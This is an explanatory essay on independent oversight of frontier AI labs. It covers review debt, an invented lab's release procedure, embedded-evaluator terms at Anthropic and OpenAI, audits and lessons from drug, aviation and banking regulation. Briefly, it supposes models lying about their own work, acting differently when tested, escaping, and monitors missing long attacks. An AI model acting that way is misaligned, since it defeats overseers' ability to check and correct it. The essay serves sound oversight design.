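Reviewing updates one at a time doesn't show whether reviewers are falling behind from one generation of models to the next. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish two figures for every new generation. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review with contents fixed in advance. That review covers what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains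 unexplained.

They avoid the phrase "time to understand" because reviewers can finish a review whose contents have been specified, but they may never fully understand a model, and even those who finish on time can be wrong about it.

The paper focuses more on "review debt", the unresolved findings about one model generation that a company carries into the training or release of the next. An invented history of Marlow's models shows why the clocks alone can mislead.

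| | Heron | Heron 2 | Heron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 200 days | 160 days | 110 days |
| Time to check | 50 days | 60 days | 70 days |
| New findings | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Findings closed before the next training run | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Findings carried forward | 2 | 8 | 22 |

The debt has grown from 2 findings to 22, even though checking always takes less time than building. A reader who looked only at the clocks might therefore think that Marlow is in control. Some of the 22 findings may concern Heron 2's dishonesty about its own work, and Heron 2 may by then be writing training code for Heron 4.

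According to the paper, neither clock measures safety. A short review may be better than a long one, and the point at which the two durations become equal is not a natural threshold for danger. A count of findings is also a limited measure, because one unexplained escape matters more than 21 spelling errors in a manual, and a team can reduce its debt by looking less carefully. Marlow would have to publish how severe the findings were and who closed them.

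The clocks need a rule requiring the laboratory to state in advance what it must complete before the next training run or release, such as particular tests, reviews of serious incidents, and a written decision on each known uncertainty. An outside supervisor would decide whether the laboratory had done so and would publish any exception. The supervisor would also keep the clocks, because a laboratory could shorten its time to check by narrowing the review, or make a hurried project look longer by backdating the start of building.

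A laboratory can publish its figures and its rule on its own, without revealing how its models work. Under the proposal, the rule would become binding only after a set number of laboratories had signed up, so that the first to join would not have to stop while their rivals continued. This makes the first step easy but weak, because until then a laboratory that crosses its own threshold only has to explain itself. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in more laboratories keeping such records. No laboratory has yet tried the scheme, and the case for it rests on comparisons with older institutions.

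### A procedure for Heron 2

The methods compensate for some of one another's weaknesses. Marlow could combine them by placing every change in one of four classes.

| Class | Examples | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Retraining against new jailbreaks within an approved plan | Heron 2 passes the plan's tests within the permitted number of attempts | Outside reviewers examine a random sample |
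| Screened | Edited instructions, a longer time limit, a cheaper classifier | Someone outside the team answers the eight questions in writing, and any "yes" moves the change to the next class | Reviewers receive a monthly summary |
| Separately approved | A new tool, memory between sessions, a new group of users, a long RL run | Outside reviewers check the whole system | The reviewed version becomes the new baseline |
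| Protective | Closing an escape route, blocking a type of request | None, if the change only takes access away | Reviewers examine it within five days |

The class determines the least review that a change receives. Steps 3 to 5 can require more:

1. Marlow records the hash and settings of every part of the approved system. This version is the baseline.
2. Someone who does not work on the update assigns its class. If two classes seem possible, the stricter one applies.
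3. Marlow compares each new version with the baseline, using separate limits for each dangerous capability and each kind of misbehaviour. Exceeding any limit triggers a full review, even if the change was planned.
4. Marlow gives the new version to 2 per cent of customers for two days and monitors them before giving it to the rest. A serious event that staff cannot explain returns everyone to the previous version.
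5. The approval expires after six months. If reviewers have not renewed it, Heron 2 goes back to the last version that passed a full review, with later protective changes still in place.
6. Marlow does not start training Heron 3 until it has closed every severe finding about Heron 2 or an outside reviewer has accepted the remaining risk in writing.

The team has barely enough time for this work. The sorted updates take 30 team-weeks. Giving a full three-week review to five of the 20 planned updates, chosen at random, would take another 15, and two renewals add 6. The total is 51 of the team's 52 weeks, which leaves one week for incidents and illness. Marlow should hire a second team or update Heron 2 less often.

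Sampling would still miss some misclassified updates. If two of the 20 planned updates belonged in a stricter class, a random sample of five would include at least one of them only 45 per cent of the time. Comparison with the baseline might catch the rest, but only if the tests measured whatever had changed. If an update made Heron 2 slightly better at flattering its users and nobody tested for flattery, the update would pass every step.

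Reviewers may also become less willing to let an approval expire as more people depend on the model. If 300 hospitals use the current version, reviewers will hesitate to send them back to one that is six months old and works less well, and may renew a doubtful approval instead. Starting each renewal six weeks early would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

Published weights are beyond the procedure altogether, since the copies keep working after the approval has expired.

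The procedure also assumes that Heron 2 has distinct versions. If Marlow let it learn from every conversation, its weights would change from minute to minute, and two customers might be using different systems. Marlow could freeze a copy each midnight and test that, but by the time the tests finished, customers would be using a later model that nobody had tested.

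## Checking that reviewers are independent and that review changes decisions

Marlow's procedure for Heron 2 gives outside reviewers a lot to do. Suppose Marlow chose these reviewers, pays them $3 million a year and can end their contract with 30 days' notice. They may be honest and able, but they know which findings would put the contract at risk, and others cannot tell how much that has influenced their work.

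### Questions to ask about a reviewer

The answers to most of these questions should be in the reviewer's contract.

| Question | Answer that supports independence | Answer that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer? | An outside body, using published criteria | The company approves each person |
| Who pays? | A public levy, or a fund with many contributors | The company under review |
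| Who can dismiss the reviewer? | The outside body, for stated reasons | The company, at short notice |
| What can the reviewer see? | What an employee doing similar work could see, with a list of exceptions | Documents the company selects |
| Who can speak to the reviewer? | Any employee, in private | Employees on an approved list |
| Who controls publication? | The reviewer, with narrow redactions marked in the text | The company |
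| Where does a disagreement go? | To a named executive, then the board, then an outside body, with a deadline at each step | Back to the person who made the decision |
| Can anyone outside stop the work? | Yes, for listed actions, and they have tested the stop | No |

Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because one bad answer can cancel several good ones. For example, a reviewer who can read every file but publish nothing is of little use to the public.

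Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay evaluators from a pooled fund, so that no laboratory directly pays the people who examine it. They also propose a small body to judge laboratories' public answers about who can stop what. No contributor could provide more than 20 per cent of that body's budget, so it would need at least five contributors. Pooling stops one company from punishing a reviewer by withholding money. However, all the contributors may prefer lenient reviewers, so a levy set by law would be safer.

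Companies also have legitimate reasons to limit access. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions their worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Banning evaluators from joining a competitor for a year would address this and damage the review less than hiding the files would.

### Advisers, auditors, evaluators and supervisors

People with very different powers call themselves independent reviewers.

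| Role | Work | Power if the company is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommends good practice | None, since the company may ignore the advice |
| Auditor | Compares the company's conduct with a written standard, usually afterwards | Can report a failure or refuse to sign |
| Embedded evaluator | Works inside the company and examines models and practices during development | Can warn, and can publish within agreed terms |
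| Supervisor with stop authority | Has similar access and may halt listed actions | Can order the company to stop |

Britain's AI Security Institute acts as an adviser when it proposes technical standards. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

An embedded evaluator can see problems that a tester with only the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Apollo sells this kind of work, but its argument is sound regardless.

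According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, an evaluator lacks three things that a bank supervisor has: funding that does not come from the bank, a known series of steps from asking a question to issuing an order, and the power to issue that order. Supervisors use the milder steps far more often than orders, but a bank takes a warning seriously because it knows an order may follow.

Giving visiting evaluators the authority to halt a project also has a drawback, because engineers may be less open with them than with evaluators who can only write reports. One remedy is to have the evaluators gather the evidence and let a separate supervisor decide whether to halt the project.

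### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that a team from METR had started work. The same post says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and offices.

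OpenAI announced agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. The table compares the two programmes.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | Selected models, records and systems, different for each assessor |
| Main limits | No user data, legal information or details of model architecture | No access to internal Slack, and restrictions on staff contacts |
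| Length | Intended to continue | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic may require redactions in categories set beforehand | Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Power to stop work | None announced | None announced |

The entries on Anthropic's limits come from *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*, an Italian report by TecnoAndroid. The report also says that Anthropic will sort its evaluators into three tiers with different access and publication rights, so readers of an evaluation should check which tier produced it.

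Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list of contacts approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule deters the employees a reviewer most needs to hear from. OpenAI responds that assessors may ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

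Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of a research team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. The blog thezvi identifies a larger gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although such checks were a main purpose of the original idea.

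The four assessors also differ in independence. METR will set its own priorities, though only within OpenAI's largest RL run. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training and write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so by the definitions above it is closer to an adviser. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Even so, the terms have improved since the summer. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing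 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out in advance what its staff will assess and under what conditions.

Lack of time also limits reviewers. Even with perfect access, an evaluator with too few hours has to rely on summaries and can miss what they leave out. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators had six days on site in total and so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

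#### When an evaluator disagrees

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project team, read METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research alongside Anthropic's scaling policy. She concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could publish its estimate, but it could not require Anthropic to accept Cotra's reading or act on it.

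Outsiders could not easily settle the question either, because Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public, but it does not apply to a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms.

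Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run 25 days after the report appeared. Only a record of how the company reached its decision could show whether the report caused the delay.

### Auditors, state legislation and a standards body

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document in which each company pledges internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both.

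The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes whatever the auditor finds, so the accord allows disagreements to be escalated, but only within the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Two auditors could therefore both report success after checking different things.

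Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

Illinois SB 315 centres on outside audits of whether large frontier developers comply with their own safety frameworks. California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, given people a way to report misconduct, and restricted auditors from moving straight to a job with a company they had audited.

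The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. A certifier that competes for customers has a reason to be lenient, since a developer could take its model to another certifier. The state would have to withdraw approval from lax certifiers often enough to deter leniency.

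Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed testing the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

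FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it, and a government agency oversees its rules. Without a similar law, a developer that disliked a ruling from the AI body could leave. Smaller companies worry instead that they would have no practical choice but to join. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large laboratories of forming a "cartel". Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions from competition law.

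Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for compulsory independent evaluation and a regulator with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had published no draft law or starting date.

| Body | Position in early December 2026 | What it can do about a decision |
|---|---|---|
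| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Under contract | Report only |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Report to the board committee |
| Auditors under Illinois SB 315 | State audit legislation | Report on compliance |
| Certifiers under California SB 813 | 2025 proposal | Refuse a certificate, without stopping the model |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Undecided |
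| Australian regulator | Announced, with no draft law | Undecided |
| European Commission | Powers in force | Can restrict supply in the EU, but not directly halt training |

The European Commission is thus the only body in the table that can already block something.

### A record of each decision

A reviewer's influence is hard to see unless someone writes down what changed. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose keeping a record of every consequential decision, started before anyone acts on the decision. The record would cover the evidence and who supplied it, the challenge, who made the decision, whether the company could still stop or undo it, and the outcome.

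Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review. Readers should take that interest into account, especially because the paper contains no trial showing that such records improve decisions about AI.

A completed record for the third stage of Heron 2's release might look like this.

| Entry | Record 118, opened 11 May |
|---|---|
| Decision proposed | Give Heron 2 to 2 per cent of paying customers from 14 May |
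| Evidence | N. Adeyemi's safeguards team: the monitor caught 44 of 50 staged attacks. Stage 2 produced 300,000 sessions with no unexplained serious event. Nobody has tested tasks longer than ten hours |
| Challenge, 12 May | L. Brandt, outside reviewer: all six missed attacks were among the 12 that lasted more than four hours, so the monitor misses half of long attacks |
| Answer, 13 May | Accepted. Customers' tasks may last no more than four hours until the monitor catches at least 11 of 12 long attacks |
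| Decider | M. Ferreira, head of deployment |
| Reversibility | The duty officer can close access. An unannounced test on 9 May took 22 minutes. Marlow cannot undo what customers have already done with Heron 2 |
| Outcome, added 15 June | No unexplained serious event. A repaired monitor caught 11 of 12 long attacks on 2 June, and Ferreira lifted the limit under record 131 |

The challenge was useful because it was specific. The overall catch rate of 88 per cent had obscured a 50 per cent rate for long attacks, and the answer to the challenge changed what customers could do.

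An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary stating that the record exists, who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor would keep Brandt's name confidential so that a junior employee in the same position could object without being punished. If Ferreira had overruled a warning and harm had followed, her name would appear in the record.

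Naming the person who makes a decision can make that person timid. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such a person to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore judge decision-makers on how they reached a decision rather than on how it turned out. Someone who ignored a warning without giving a written reason would fail that review.

The record can also become a formality. Marlow could make the decision on Monday, ask for a challenge on Tuesday and file both on Wednesday. Automatic timestamps would show that the challenge came after the decision, but they wouldn't reveal whether the challenger had raised a harmless point just to fill the space. For that reason, the supervisor should sometimes choose the challenger.

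### What to measure

Suppose Marlow's reviewers examined 40 consequential decisions in a year. They approved 27 unchanged, approved nine after a challenge had changed them, and refused four.

| Measure | How to count it | Marlow's year |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after a challenge | Count changes to timing, users, functions or safeguards made before the decision took effect | 9 of 40 |
| Tested stops | Halt real work without warning while an outsider watches | 5 of 6 worked |
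| Time from first warning to assessment | Start at the first recorded sign and end at a written judgement of its severity | Median 6.5 days, longest over 60 |
| Overrides | Count written objections that the decider rejected, with the reasons | 3 |
| Later reversals | Count approvals withdrawn and refusals overturned within a year | 2 of 36 approvals, 1 of 4 refusals |

Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the first measure the most informative because it shows review having an effect before anyone needs a stop. But a team could easily inflate it by leaving an obvious fault in each proposal for the reviewer to find, so someone independent should read a sample of the changes and discard the trivial ones.

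The median time to assessment can be misleading if it leaves out warnings that nobody has assessed. Marlow received 12 warnings and assessed eight of them, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8 and 9 days. The other four have been open for more than 60 days. The median for the eight assessed warnings is three days, and it would be even lower if Marlow never opened the hard ones. The median for all 12 is 6.5 days, as shown in the table. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the first unauthorised traffic and an understanding of it.

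Overrides and reversals are more useful when considered together. If reviewers had objected in writing before both of the approvals that Marlow later withdrew, its deciders are probably dismissing good advice. If reviewers had not objected before either one, they are missing problems.

All these numbers are small. With nine changes in 40 decisions, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 38 per cent, so a rise to 12 changes the next year might be chance. Marlow should publish the counts with their definitions and should not set targets for them.

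#### Why approval rates and counts of stops mislead

Marlow's reviewers approved 36 of 40 decisions. That could mean the reviewers approve almost anything, or that teams prepare well because they expect hard questions.

An example shows how little the rate reveals. Suppose one proposal in 100 is dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses 80 per cent of dangerous proposals and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of safe ones. Her overall refusal rate is

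0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0575

or 5.75 per cent. A second reviewer refuses 5.75 per cent of proposals at random without reading any of them. Both have the same approval rate, but in 1,000 proposals the first stops eight of the ten dangerous ones, while the second stops fewer than one on average.

An outside body could test reviewers by adding ten invented files with known flaws to the year's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The files should look like ordinary applications, and the body should reveal that they are invented before anyone acts on them.

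A count of stops is just as ambiguous. Many stops may come from an alert supervisor or from a company that keeps proposing dangerous work, and a year without stops may mean that the company behaved well or that the supervisor was afraid to act. The reasons given for each stop and the tests of whether it works are more informative than the total.

### Lessons from drug trials

The FDA can place a proposed drug trial on hold, a power that most AI reviewers lack, and it does so for a minority of applications. Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, two FDA scientists, studied 1,410 applications submitted to the agency's drug centre in 2013 and found that it had placed 125 of them, or 8.9 per cent, on hold. Every company knew that the agency could say no, though an outsider who saw only the 91 per cent approval rate might suspect that the review was a formality.

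A hold is also less final than a refusal. The company can reply after correcting the dose, the manufacturing or the safety tests, and the FDA must answer a complete reply within 30 days. Many held trials go ahead in a changed form. By the measures above, those trials count as decisions changed after a challenge. A reader needs to know what changed as well as how many holds the agency lifted, because a lifted hold may have been a mistake if the trial didn't change, but may have saved lives if it led to a lower dose.

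The comparison with AI has limits. The FDA receives well over a thousand applications a year and can learn from them which faults matter, whereas the few companies that build frontier models make perhaps dozens of comparable decisions. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which a drug cannot do. Trial participants agree to the risk and can stop taking the drug, unlike the people an escaped AI agent might harm.

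### Lessons from the Boeing 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these employees act for the agency while the company pays their salaries, so they fail several questions on the checklist.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 (91 per cent). Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

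A congressional committee's final report, also published in 2020, cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the responding employees who acted for the FAA, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The report also describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency.

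The case is evidence for protecting employees' access to an outside reviewer, which OpenAI's approved list narrows. It does not show that every kind of delegation fails, since manufacturers' employees had helped certify many safe aircraft. The FAA also had too few engineers to do all the work itself.

The FAA also had the power to certify aircraft, though it delegated much of that work, whereas no American agency yet certifies frontier models. Aviation engineers have accepted ways to classify a failure as catastrophic and to estimate how quickly a pilot will react, but AI reviewers would have no methods as settled for models. Regulators could ground every 737 MAX after the second crash, but no regulator could halt all use of a model whose weights anyone can download.

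### Lessons from Credit Suisse

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, met most of the checklist's criteria. Banks fund it through compulsory fees but cannot dismiss its staff, and it can inspect banks and restrict their business. It still did not prevent Credit Suisse's failure in March 2023.

According to FINMA's own report on the collapse, published that December, the regulator carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022. It identified 382 points that required action and rated the risk as high or critical in 113 of them. Judged by its inspections and findings, FINMA would have appeared very effective.

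These figures do not measure how often the bank changed its conduct. FINMA reported that its measures had reached their limits and asked for stronger powers, including powers to fine banks and hold senior managers responsible. Its defenders can therefore argue that it lacked tools, while critics can argue that it did not use the strongest ones it had, and both may be right. A record of each decision not to act would have helped settle this.

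Credit Suisse's published capital ratio also didn't reveal the danger the bank was in. At the end of 2022, the bank reported a core capital ratio of 14.1 per cent, comfortably above the minimum, but it needed rescuing less than three months later. Capital protects a bank against losses, but the immediate danger was that customers were withdrawing their money. An AI company could likewise publish good refusal rates when its main weakness was in its sandbox.

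Bank supervisors prefer to work quietly because a public order against a weak bank can frighten its customers and cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. AI supervisors mostly lack this reason for caution, since an order to halt a training run costs the developer money but does not make the model more dangerous. However, the Swiss authorities could arrange for another bank, UBS, to take over Credit Suisse within a weekend, and there is no comparable rescue after someone has stolen a model's weights.
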